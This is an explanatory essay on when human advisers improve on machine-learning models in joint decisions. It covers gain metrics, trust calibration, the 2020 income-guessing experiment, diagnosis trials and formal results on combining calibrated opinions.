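# When Human Advisers Add Value Beyond Calibrated Trust in AI-Assisted Decisions

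## How a person and a model reach a joint decision

In AI-assisted decision making, a person and a machine-learning model each assess the same case, and the joint decision combines the person's judgement with the model's output. Doctors diagnose patients this way, and forensic experts use the same approach to compare faces and voices. The person is the adviser, whether she makes the final choice or reports her view to someone who does. Much research focuses on the adviser's trust in the model, because people who trust a model too much or too little make avoidable mistakes. But even an adviser who knows exactly how much to trust the model may not improve on its output.

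### A risk score and a conversation

*Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, the protocol of a randomized trial, describes a model that uses an emergency patient's age, sex and the laboratory results available in the first two hours to estimate the chance that the patient will die within 31 days. The model ranked patients well in three other hospitals, where its area under the curve, the chance that it ranks a patient who will die above one who will survive, ranged from 0.88 to 0.98. In the trial, the treating physician sees the model's score.

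The physician can also learn things from talking to the patient. Suppose the model gives a 74-year-old woman a 10% risk, but she tells the physician that she has fallen twice this week, has stopped taking her heart tablets and has nobody at home. Her blood tests may reflect the missed tablets, but they are unlikely to reflect the lack of help at home. The physician may then save her life by admitting her when a rule based on the score alone would have sent her home. But the physician may also give too much weight to a moving story and fill a bed that someone else needed.

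Finding out which happens more often requires measuring three things on the same patients: the physician's accuracy without the score (the human alone), the score's accuracy with a fixed cut-off and no physician (the model alone), and the physician's accuracy with the score (the joint decision). The MARS-ED investigators plan to count how often physicians change the treatment plan after seeing the score. That count shows whether the score influences physicians, but not whether the new plans are better than the old ones or than what the score alone would have produced.

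### Three gains

Write H for the accuracy of the human alone, M for the model alone and J for the joint decision. Researchers then have three differences to choose from:

- the gain over the human alone, J − H
- the gain over the model alone, J − M
- the gain over the better of the two, J − max(H, M)

The gain over the model measures what the person contributes, which here is how much better the joint decision is than one based on the score alone. The gain over the human alone measures the model's contribution by comparing the joint decision with the one the physician would make without the score.

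The gain over the better of the two always equals the smaller of the gains over the person and over the model. When the model is stronger alone, it equals the gain over the model. When the person is stronger alone, it equals the gain over the person, so it again measures the model's contribution. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows both situations. In classifying images of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the model 73% and the two together 90%, so the model added 9 points to the people and the people added 17 to the model. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the model 73% and the two together 69%. Comparing only people's accuracy with and without the model would show a gain of 14 points but miss that the two together were 4 points less accurate than the model alone.

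Vaccaro and colleagues call a positive gain over the human "augmentation" and a positive gain over the better of the two "synergy". Synergy is close to what others call complementarity, which Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, define as the conditions under which teams outperform either humans alone or AI systems alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a binary property, which an interaction either achieves or does not. This makes it a good test of whether combining was worthwhile, but a poor measure of how much the person contributed. If the bird-watchers had ignored the model, J would have stayed at 81%, which is not complementarity but is still 8 points above the model alone.

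A hospital that is considering buying a model for its physicians needs to know how much the two together gain over the physicians alone. If it already has the model and is considering whether a physician should review the output, it needs to know the gain over the model alone.

A medical trial can show that a model helps clinicians without showing that the clinicians add anything to the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases to diagnose. The clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources only, 85% when a customized version of GPT-4 gave its opinion first, and 82% when it gave its opinion second. Both improvements were statistically significant, and the trial's summary reports them first. GPT-4 alone scored 87% according to the results section and 90% according to the abstract. Its score did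 not differ significantly from the assisted clinicians' scores, so the trial does not show whether working with clinicians made the diagnoses better or worse than the model's own.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found a starker version of the same pattern. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone had a median of 92%.

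| Task | Human alone | Model alone | Joint | Gain over human | Gain over model | Gain over the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +17 | +9 |
| Fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Diagnosis, model first (Everett and colleagues) | 75 | 87 | 85 | +10 | −2 | −2 |
| Diagnosis, model second (Everett and colleagues) | 75 | 87 | 82 | +7 | −5 | −5 |
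| Diagnosis, GPT-4 on request (Goh and colleagues) | 74 | 92 | 76 | +2 | −16 | −16 |

*Scores in percent, gains in percentage points. The diagnosis rows are scores on a grading scheme, not shares of correct diagnoses.*

The gain over the model alone is also hard to estimate precisely in a small study. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the odds of success for assisted physicians were 1.24 times those of the AI alone, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 3.44. That interval is compatible with physicians halving the AI's odds of success or tripling them.

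Most researchers do not test the model by itself. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 1,955 comparisons between people with and without generative AI, and only 171 included a measurement of the AI alone. In those 171, the joint decision was on average worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Omitting this measurement is reasonable where law or safety rules out full automation, because the useful question is then whether the tool helps the people who must decide anyway. But an improvement over unaided people does not show that the people add anything to what the model could do alone.

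A negative gain over the model should be puzzling, since a person who has nothing to add could simply copy its answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the point precisely for an ideal decision-maker, one who knows how her own information, the model's output and the outcome go together. Let L stand for expected loss, the average cost of her errors. The gain she gets from access to the model is then

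L(human alone) − L(human with model) = v(A | H),

where v(A | H) is the marginal value of the model's information A to someone who already holds the human's information H. This cannot be negative, because an ideal decision-maker ignores what does not help. Exchange the two parties and the same reasoning gives v(H | A), the value of the person's information to someone who already has the model's. That is the most she could contribute. What she does contribute, J − M, is this value minus whatever the two of them lose in combining their judgements. A measured gain of zero can therefore mean that the adviser knew nothing extra, or that she knew a good deal and lost as much again by overruling the model when it was right.

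### Trust, reliance and confidence

Work on trust aims to reduce losses of this kind. Trust is the person's belief that the model will be right. Researchers who want something they can observe usually measure reliance, which is what she does with the model's output. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) recorded how often people switched to the model's answer after giving their own. They counted only the cases where the two answers differed, because a person who already agrees with the model has no choice to make. They measured behaviour rather than relying on questionnaires because earlier studies had suggested that the trust people report is a poor guide to what they do.

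An adviser over-relies on a model when she accepts answers she should have rejected, for instance by treating its suggestion as settled and looking no further. She under-relies when she rejects answers she should have accepted, perhaps because she dislikes automation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinicians who answered before reading the model's opinion could then revise their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The 12 look like over-reliance. Under-reliance is harder to see in these counts because the score stays the same both when a clinician wrongly rejects the model's opinion and when she is right to stand firm. A low joint score does not prove under-reliance either. The physicians studied by Goh and colleagues may have dismissed good suggestions from GPT-4, or they may have written prompts that never produced good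 suggestions. The investigators lean towards the second explanation.

Raising trust across the board does not cure both faults. If a hospital tells its physicians that a model is excellent, they will follow it more often when it is right and also when it is wrong. Trust calibration is the narrower aim of matching reliance to the chance that the model is right on the case at hand. The usual instrument is a confidence score, the model's stated probability that its answer is correct. (A risk score converts easily. If a model puts the risk of death at 12% and must answer yes or no, its answer is "will survive", with a confidence of 88%.)

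A model's confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 cases with 80% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence. If the score is calibrated, about 80 answers in the first group and about 60 in the second are right. If only 65 in the first group are right, the model is overconfident, and an adviser who trusts the score will over-rely on the model through no fault of her own.

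The adviser knows from a calibrated score that about 20 answers in the first group are wrong, but not which ones. She has good reason to doubt the model in the second group, but replacing its answers with her own helps only if she is right more than 60 times in 100 on those cases.

### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists argued over a simpler form of this problem long before machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* whether an expert's judgement or a statistical rule better predicts outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives three conditions for the comparison: the question has a small number of possible outcomes, the expert and the rule receive the same data, and both are scored by their average success over many cases. Meehl concluded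 that the rule would never do worse under these conditions. Later reviews have largely supported him. A review from 2000 covered 136 predictions: experts were substantially better in fewer than 6%, rules were ahead by at least five percentage points in 46%, and the rest were close.

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition. If 70% of people with identical records reoffend, predicting "will reoffend" for all of them is right 70% of the time. Nobody who has only the record can do better, because it gives no way to tell these people apart. A rule fitted to past rates will make the same prediction, provided that the future resembles the past, so an expert who departs from the rule can only lose accuracy.

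The condition that the person and the model have equal data matters most here, and Meehl gave an example of what happens without it. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't include the injury, so anyone who has seen the cast will rightly put the chance that he goes near zero.

Meehl granted all of this but still insisted on counting how often such overrides are right. Suppose that over 100 Fridays the table's prediction is right 90 times, and that a colleague of the professor may overrule it. If she does so on 4 Fridays, each time because of a real obstacle, the joint decision is right 94 times. If she has the same private knowledge but overrules the table on 10 Fridays, and only 4 of the obstacles are real, she corrects 4 errors but introduces 6, and the total falls to 88.

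The written cases in the diagnosis trials nearly meet Meehl's terms, since the physician and the model read the same information. Goh and colleagues note that such cases leave out patient interviews. A physician in the emergency department, by contrast, has facts that the model's inputs do not contain. Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make the joint decisions more accurate, and they suspected that their participants had too few such facts. If they are right, even an adviser who trusts the model correctly on every case may need facts the model lacks to improve the joint decision.

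## The 2020 experiment in which better-calibrated trust did not improve decisions

The claim that calibrating trust need not improve decisions comes from two experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran at IBM Research. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had used the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A confidence score gives a person a rough idea of where that line is, so Zhang and colleagues expected it to help people calibrate their trust and make better decisions with the model.

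### Guessing incomes

Participants guessed whether real respondents to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey earned more than $50,000 a year. For each respondent, participants saw eight attributes: age, sex, race, marital status, years of education, type of employer, occupation and weekly working hours. The model used the same eight, except in a variant described below.

The researchers recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Crowd workers have no special skill at guessing incomes, so the researchers put a hint next to each attribute showing how many out of 10 people with that value earn more than $50,000. For managers the hint was 5. Participants still had to work out how to combine eight such hints. They practised on 20 cases with feedback and then did 40 for money, gaining 5 cents for each correct final answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong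 one.

On each case the participant gave her own answer, saw some information about the model, and then chose between her answer and the model's. The researchers varied three things:

- whether she saw the model's confidence, which they worded as the number of times out of 10 that the model is right about similar people
- whether she saw the model's answer before choosing, or had to hand the case over without knowing what the model would say
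- whether the model used all eight attributes or lacked marital status.

Combining these gives eight conditions (a 2×2×2 design), with 9 people in each.

The 40 cases included eight from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. A random sample would have contained fewer cases on which the model was unsure. This is why the model scored only 75% in the experiment, although it scored 84% on a random test sample. (It is also what a calibrated score predicts, since the midpoints of the five bands average 75%.)

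### Switching changed but accuracy did not

Participants who could not see the model's confidence switched to its answer about equally often in every confidence band. Those who could see it switched more often when confidence was above 80%, and there was little difference below that. The effect of showing confidence varied significantly from band to band (interaction F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). The pattern was the same when people had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the model's answer. So showing confidence did calibrate reliance, at least on this task. But *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of people answering questions with AI help, found that confidence was not a strong predictor of switching.

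People alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. The accuracy of their joint decisions did not differ significantly between participants who saw the model's confidence score and those who did not. The researchers had expected the joint decisions to beat the model at least where its confidence was low, but they didn't.

The lack of a significant difference does not show that the confidence score had no effect on accuracy, especially in a study this small. Only 36 people saw the score and 36 did not. With 40 answers from each person, chance alone can easily move the difference in accuracy by 3 percentage points either way. The real effect was probably smaller than that. A participant who switched on every disagreement would go from 65% to 75%, so one who switched on an extra tenth of them would gain about 1 point, which the experiment could not have detected.

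Larger experiments suggest that the effect is small or absent. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) tested 445 people on three datasets, including the census data. People who saw the model's prediction and its uncertainty were slightly more accurate than those who saw only the prediction (p = .049). But only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty did better than the model. The researchers attributed this to the people and the model having the same information.

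Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, used the income task again, with about 59 people in each condition and cases on which the model was right 70% of the time. People scored 72.1% alone and 72.0% when shown the model's answer and confidence. Those shown the answer and confidence agreed with the model more often than those working alone, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

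### Cases that are hard for both

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by noting that the cases the model was unsure about were also hard for people. Participants working alone were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, although the gap was smallest where the model's confidence was low.

This has a strong consequence. The question has only two possible answers, so whenever the person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. Cases where both are right or both are wrong add equally to the two scores, which means that within any band

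M − H = (share of cases where only the model is right) − (share where only the person is right).

If M is larger than H in a band, the model must be right in most of the disagreements there. M was larger in all five bands, so an average participant who knew nothing about a case except the model's confidence would have done best by always taking the model's answer, even when its confidence was 55%.

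Suppose that in 100 such cases the model is right on 55 and the person on 51, and that they disagree on 40. Of those 40, the model is right on 22 and the person on 18. If the person decides that 55% is hardly better than a coin toss and keeps her own answer on all 40, she gets 4 fewer right than if she had followed the model. Participants seemed to trust the model a little less when they saw a confidence below 60%. If this effect was real, it made their decisions slightly worse even though their trust was better calibrated.

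When the model was very confident, switching to its answer was a good idea, but people already agreed with it in most of those cases, so there were few answers left to change.

The researchers call this situation an alignment of error boundaries, meaning that people are likely to err where the model is likely to err. They suggest it as a possible reason for their result but leave open how to measure it. Figures from Ma and colleagues give a rough measure on the same task. When the model was right, unaided people were right about 80% of the time. Since they were right on 72.1% of all cases, they must have been right on only about 54% of the cases the model got wrong, which is close to guessing.

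But the alignment wasn't complete, because some people did get some of those cases right. Ma and colleagues used each participant's earlier answers to estimate how likely she was to be right on a new case, then encouraged her to rely on herself or the model, whichever was more likely to be right. With the three methods they tried, joint accuracy was between 75% and 77%, better than either people or the model alone, though only one method was significantly better than showing the model's confidence. So always following the model is the best rule only for someone who has nothing but the model's confidence to go on, and someone who also knows which cases she is good at may do better.

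*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports the same obstacle. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people on average. The best rule for combining their answers by confidence gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone, because the AI's confidence did not reliably indicate which items people would have done better on. On this account, large gains require people and AI to make mistakes on different items.

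The design of the 2020 experiment made it likely that participants and the model would make the same mistakes. The researchers calculated the hints from the model's own training data, so participants worked from a crude summary of what the model had learned in full. Experts with years of experience might make different mistakes. Crowd workers guessing incomes for a few cents also have little in common with a physician who must answer for her decisions, although the bonus gave them some reason to try. The experiment shows that people can follow a confidence score without making detectably better decisions. The idea that more knowledge of their own would have improved those decisions is a conjecture.

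### An extra attribute worth one point

One part of the experiment looks like a test of that conjecture. Half the participants worked with the model that did not use marital status, the most important of the eight attributes for predicting income. The researchers told these participants that the model lacked this attribute, and marked it in the table as extra information for them. These participants seem to be in the position of the colleague who knew about Professor Glotz's broken leg.

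Yet they relied on the model as much as the others did (p = .79), and the extra attribute made no significant difference to joint accuracy overall. Marital status had little to add, since the model without it was still 83% accurate on the random test sample, against 84% for the full model. Even an ideal adviser who combined marital status perfectly with the weaker model's output could have expected to gain only about 1 percentage point on such a sample. The result therefore doesn't establish that private information is unhelpful or that people cannot use it.

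Marital status can be the most important attribute and still add little, because importance reflects how much the full model uses an attribute, while marginal value is what the attribute adds once the other seven are already in use. Age, sex and working hours probably provide much of the same information about income.

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in the United States in 1994. Someone who knew nothing about the people in a random sample could therefore answer "below" for everybody and be right about 76% of the time. All eight attributes together add roughly 8 percentage points to that, and marital status accounts for 1 of those points when the model already has the other seven attributes.

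Marital status may have been somewhat more useful in the experiment, which had more borderline cases than a random sample. Even so, 36 people per model is too few to detect a gain of a point or two. Zhang and colleagues designed the condition to test whether people trust a model less when they believe they have more information than it does, not to measure the value of private information. The condition is good evidence on that question, but very little can be learned from it about an adviser who knows something important. Later experimenters have given people more useful private information.

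### Explanations and fake hotel reviews

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the confidence score with an explanation of each prediction, a bar chart showing how strongly each attribute pushed the prediction towards "above" or "below" $50,000. If the bars in the two directions nearly cancel out, the model's confidence is low, so a careful reader could in principle work out the confidence from the chart.

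Nine new participants saw these charts. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment who had seen the full model's answers, one with confidence scores and one without. People who saw explanations switched about as often as people who saw only the answer (p = .66), and did not switch more when the model was more confident. Their joint accuracy was slightly but not significantly lower. The researchers suspect that the charts looked equally sensible whether or not the model was sure, because marital status often appeared as the main reason in both cases.

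Nine people recruited separately from the comparison groups are weak evidence, but larger studies also found no clear gain in accuracy from explanations. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also used census income data and had 50 people in each condition. Adding an explanation to the model's prediction made no significant difference to accuracy (p = .28). In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% accurate after also seeing an explanation, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

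An earlier study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), seems to contradict this finding. Participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with 80 people in each condition. People alone were right 51.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Seeing the model's answer raised this to 61.9%. Also highlighting the words that most influenced the model's answer raised it to 72.5%, and telling people the model's accuracy instead raised it to 74.6%.

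The difference is that this model was right 87% of the time, 36 points more often than people. When a model is that far ahead, following it more often will improve people's decisions, even if they can't tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Lai and Tan found that people accepted the model's correct answers more often than its incorrect ones in all five conditions where they measured this, but the difference was significant in only two. Zhang and colleagues noticed that explanations and accuracy statements made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers.

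A short calculation shows how little telling them apart mattered. People who saw the highlighted words gave the same answer as the model on 78.7% of reviews. Suppose they had no idea which of its answers were right. They would then be right on 87% of the reviews where they followed it and on 13% of those where they did not, so their accuracy would be

0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% ≈ 71.2%.

These participants actually scored 72.5%. Nearly all of their improvement came from following the model more often, and only about 1 point came from knowing when to follow it. Even random highlighting, which carried no information about the review, made people follow the model more. The most accurate group scored 74.6%, 12 points below the model alone, so its members would have done better by copying all of the model's answers.

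## How much calibrated trust can add

For yes-or-no questions, we can calculate how much calibrated trust can improve on the model alone. The amount depends on where the adviser is more accurate than the model.

### An upper limit and a worked example

Since one of the two is right whenever they disagree, someone who always chose correctly between them would fail only on the cases where both are wrong. This gives an upper limit:

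highest possible J = 1 − P(both wrong) = M + P(only the person is right).

An adviser who sees only the model's confidence cannot choose this well. At best, she can follow her own judgment in the confidence bands where she is more accurate than the model, and follow the model in the rest. This beats the model alone only if she is more accurate in at least one band.

Take two advisers, Ann and Beth, who each judge the same 100 cases with the help of the same model:

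| Model's confidence | Cases | Model right | Ann right | Beth right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (93%) | 60 | 56 | 43 | 43 |
| Low (60%) | 40 | 24 | 22 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 65 | 71 |

Ann is less accurate than the model in both bands, so her best rule is to follow it every time and score 80. The average participant in the 2020 experiment was in the same position. Beth gets 9 fewer cases right than the model overall, but she is more accurate than it when its confidence is low. She should therefore follow it on the 60 high-confidence cases and rely on herself for the other 40. She then scores 56 + 28 = 84, which is 4 more than the model alone.

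Suppose that Beth and the model are both wrong on 2 of the high-confidence cases and 4 of the low-confidence ones. Choosing perfectly between their answers would score 94, so Beth's rule misses 10 cases that one of them got right. On 2 of these she follows a high-confidence model answer that is wrong, and on the other 8 she keeps her own answer when the model's low-confidence answer is right.

Better calibration can't recover these 10 cases, because the confidence score is already perfectly calibrated. Beth and the model disagree on 20 of the low-confidence cases. She is right on 12 and the model is right on 8, but the model's confidence is 60% on all 20, so she needs other information to distinguish the 12 from the 8.

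A more informative confidence score might help. Calibration only requires confidence to match accuracy on average, so a model that reported 80% confidence on all 100 cases would also be calibrated. Beth then couldn't tell which cases she is better at, and her best rule would be to follow the model every time and get 80 right.

The upper limit of 94 can also mislead because it includes lucky guesses. An adviser who answers by tossing a coin will be right on about half of the model's errors. If the model is right 80% of the time, always picking the correct answer when either of them gives it would yield 90% accuracy, even though the adviser knows nothing. Nobody could choose this well, because nothing distinguishes a lucky toss from an unlucky one. Joint accuracy far below the upper limit therefore doesn't prove that the adviser had knowledge that went unused.

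### Why relative accuracy must vary

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, generalize the reasoning about bands to any division of cases into types. For each type, let h be the person's accuracy, m the model's, and w the weight that the joint decision gives to the person, for instance how often it follows her when the two disagree. In terms of accuracy, their result is

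J − M = Cov(w, h − m) − (M − H) × (average w).

The covariance is positive when the person gets more weight on the types where she does better relative to the model. The last term is the loss from giving any weight to someone who is less accurate overall than the model. Beth gets no weight on high-confidence cases and full weight on low-confidence ones. Her covariance is 7.6 percentage points and the loss is 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, which leaves the gain of 4 percentage points.

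If the person gets the same weight on every type of case, the covariance is zero, and the joint decision therefore cannot be more accurate than the better of the person and the AI. The same is true, whatever the weights, if one of them is at least as accurate as the other on every type.

Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor and an algorithm that grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. On average, the doctor is off by 0.75 grades and the algorithm by 0.5. Patients fall into two equally common types, and the doctor's judgement gets 25% of the weight on the type where she is weaker than the algorithm and 75% on the type where she is stronger. If her errors on the two types are 1 and 0.5, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the joint error is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. If her errors are instead 1.15 and 0.35, and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8, the joint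 error falls to 0.45. The average errors and the weights are the same in both cases, but in the second the doctor and the algorithm differ more in which patients they grade accurately.

A gain is possible even when the doctor and the algorithm find the same patients harder. In another example, the doctor's errors on the two types of patient are 1.48 and 0.02 and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, so both do worse on the first type. The joint error is again 0.45, because the doctor is much more accurate on the second type. So the fact that people and the model struggled with the same cases in the 2020 experiment does not by itself rule out a gain. The obstacle is the lack of any type of case that the person can recognize and on which she does better than the model.

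These results assume that the joint error on each type lies between the person's and the model's. This assumption suits a choice between two answers, but it can fail for numerical estimates, where averaging a guess that is too high with one that is too low may be more accurate than either.

### Adding the person's own confidence

Beth could do better if she also knew when to trust herself. Suppose she feels sure on 10 of the 20 low-confidence disagreements and is right on 9 of them, but feels unsure on the other 10 and is right on only 3. If she keeps her answer when she feels sure and otherwise takes the model's, she gets 9 + 7 = 16 of the 20 right instead of 12, which raises her total from 84 to 88.

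Real people's confidence may be a much poorer guide to their accuracy. In a small preliminary study, Ma and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' stated confidence and their accuracy, so they estimated each person's chance of being right from that person's earlier answers.

Each participant first guessed 20 people's incomes. A program turned her guesses into if-then rules, such as "high earner if over 40 with a degree", which she could correct. To estimate her chance of being right on a new case, the program applied her rules to the ten most similar people whose incomes it already had and calculated how often the rules were right, giving closer matches more weight. In a test with 30 participants, comparing her estimated chance of being right with the model's confidence picked the right one in 76% of the cases where only the person or only the model was right.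 Trusting the model whenever its confidence was above 70%, and the person otherwise, picked the right one in 67% of those cases.

The main experiment tried three ways of using the estimates. Some participants saw their own estimated chance of being right beside the model's. Others had to answer before seeing the model's answer whenever their estimated chance was higher, and a third group did not see its answer in those cases. Answering first worked best and was the method that did significantly better than showing the model's confidence. Ma and colleagues put the overall improvement at "about 3-4%". Some of the potential improvement was lost because a quarter of the people who saw the estimates ignored them.

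The researchers mainly blame the small number of cases that only the person or only the model could get right. But their own figures imply that the average unaided person and the model disagreed often, on about 30% of cases, and that always choosing the right answer when they disagreed would have given about 86% accuracy. A likelier problem is that people did little better than guessing on the cases the model got wrong, so much of the apparent room for improvement probably came from lucky guesses.

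### When two calibrated opinions combine badly

If the person and the model both had calibrated confidence, following whichever was more confident would seem safe. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that it is not. Suppose a doctor and a model are each either sure of their answer (80% confidence) or unsure (60%), and that over 100 cases their results are as follows:

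| | Cases | Doctor right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sure | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the doctor sure | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Only the model sure | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor is right on 60 of the 75 cases where she is sure (80%) and on 15 of the 25 where she is unsure (60%), and the model has the same figures. Each alone is therefore right on 75 of the 100 cases. Following whichever is more confident gives only 70 right answers, with 50 from the cases where both are sure and 10 from each set of 25 where only one is sure.

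The doctor's 80% is an average over all the cases where she is sure, including the 50 where the model is also sure and both are right. When she is sure but the model is not, she is right only 40% of the time. Her confidence is calibrated only as long as she doesn't know how confident the model is.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no decision. A rule that is guaranteed to do at least as well as the least accurate party must essentially always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities or taking a majority vote can therefore do worse than the least accurate party.

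The one exception is when a calibrated adviser gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. She is then right whatever the model predicts, so the joint decision can safely follow her. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest a division of labour in which one party makes the decisions and the other only overrides obvious mistakes. The colleague who has seen Professor Glotz's plaster cast is close to certain. But 95% confidence does not guarantee that an adviser is right.

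The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that combining opinions usually fails. It also assumes that nobody has checked both parties' past answers together against the outcomes. A hospital that had done this for the doctor and model in the table would see that the less confident one is usually right when they disagree, and following that one would score 80. Combining opinions can also be safe when they are independent, but Peng and colleagues note that nobody can generally ensure this for a person and a model. The theorem is also about counting right answers. If the measure is instead the squared error of a probability, averaging the two probabilities is never worse than relying on the less accurate one.

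Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, show that the same problem can mislead a sensible decision-maker. They assume that a rational doctor who would treat a patient at some level of suspicion would also treat one about whom she or the model was more suspicious and neither was less so. This seems hard to dispute, but it can lead her astray. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 40% chance of being ill and another 200 a 60% chance:

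| | Model's score 40% | Model's score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubts illness | 30 of 50 ill (60%) | 40 of 100 ill (40%) |
| Doctor suspects illness | 10 of 50 ill (20%) | 80 of 100 ill (80%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 ill (40%) | 120 of 200 ill (60%) |

The model's score is perfectly calibrated, and the doctor's suspicion is informative: 60% of the patients she suspects are ill, against 47% of the others. But among the patients she does not suspect, a higher score means a lower chance of illness. To treat those who are more likely ill than not, she would have to treat the unsuspected patients with the lower score but not those with the higher score. A doctor who is rational in this sense would not do that. Such a doctor does best by treating only the patients she suspects who also score 60%, which is the right decision for 200 of the 300 patients, while the best possible rule is right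 for 210.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the remedy human-aligned calibration. The score must be calibrated overall and also aligned with the doctor's own confidence. Alignment means that if her confidence or the score rises and the other does not fall, the chance of illness must not fall. A rational doctor could then adopt the best policy.

One way to do this is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the patients she doubts would get new scores of 60% and 40%, and those she suspects would get 20% and 80%. She could then treat everyone with a score above 50% and be right for 210 patients. But the system would have to collect her opinion before calculating the score, which few systems do.

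The evidence that alignment helps in practice is thin. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognizing cities and guessing incomes. The scores were best aligned for cities, the only task on which people with the model's help beat the model alone. But the tasks can differ in many other ways. The researchers call for an experiment that compares aligned and unaligned scores on the same task.

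### Following too often or on the wrong cases

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when a person accepts the model's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. By that standard, Beth over-relies whenever she follows the model at 93% confidence and it turns out to be wrong, even though following it was the best decision she could have made. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. They split the shortfall into two parts:

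- **Reliance loss** is the cost of following the model too often or too rarely overall.
- **Discrimination loss** is the cost of following it the right number of times but on the wrong cases.

Beth disagrees with the model on 37 of the 100 cases. If she has only the model's confidence to guide her, she should follow it on the 17 where its confidence is high, which gives her a score of 84. If she follows it on all 37, she scores 80, and the 4 lost points are reliance loss. If she follows it on 17 chosen at random, she can expect to score about 75, and the 9 lost points are discrimination loss. So an adviser who relies on the model exactly as often as she should can do worse than one who always defers to it.

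Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, in which people answered law-school admission questions with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The joint decisions were more accurate than those of people alone or the AI alone, but adding explanations didn't improve them further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. People did follow the AI too often, but correcting this alone would have gained them very little, because most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

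The size of that loss is uncertain. The main estimate assumes an ideal decision-maker who in effect knows which answers were right, so it counts lucky guesses as missed opportunities. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions.

Calibrating general trust in a model mainly reduces reliance loss. Reducing discrimination loss requires information that distinguishes one case from another, and a confidence score provides only some of that information.

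### When calibration alone pays

Calibrating trust is most useful when people make too little use of a much stronger model. If an adviser follows the model on a share s of their disagreements, with no idea which of its answers are right, her expected accuracy is

J = H + s × (M − H).

Ann scores 65 if she never follows the model, 72.5 if she follows it on a random half of their disagreements and 80 if she always does. With a confidence score, she would know which disagreements to follow it on first, because 13 of the 15 points she could gain come from the high-confidence cases. Calibrated trust makes Ann more accurate than she was alone, but the joint decision is still no more accurate than the model.

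Similarly, when Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment, in which people judged hotel reviews, they found that even the best possible combination of people's answers with the model's was only marginally better than the model alone.

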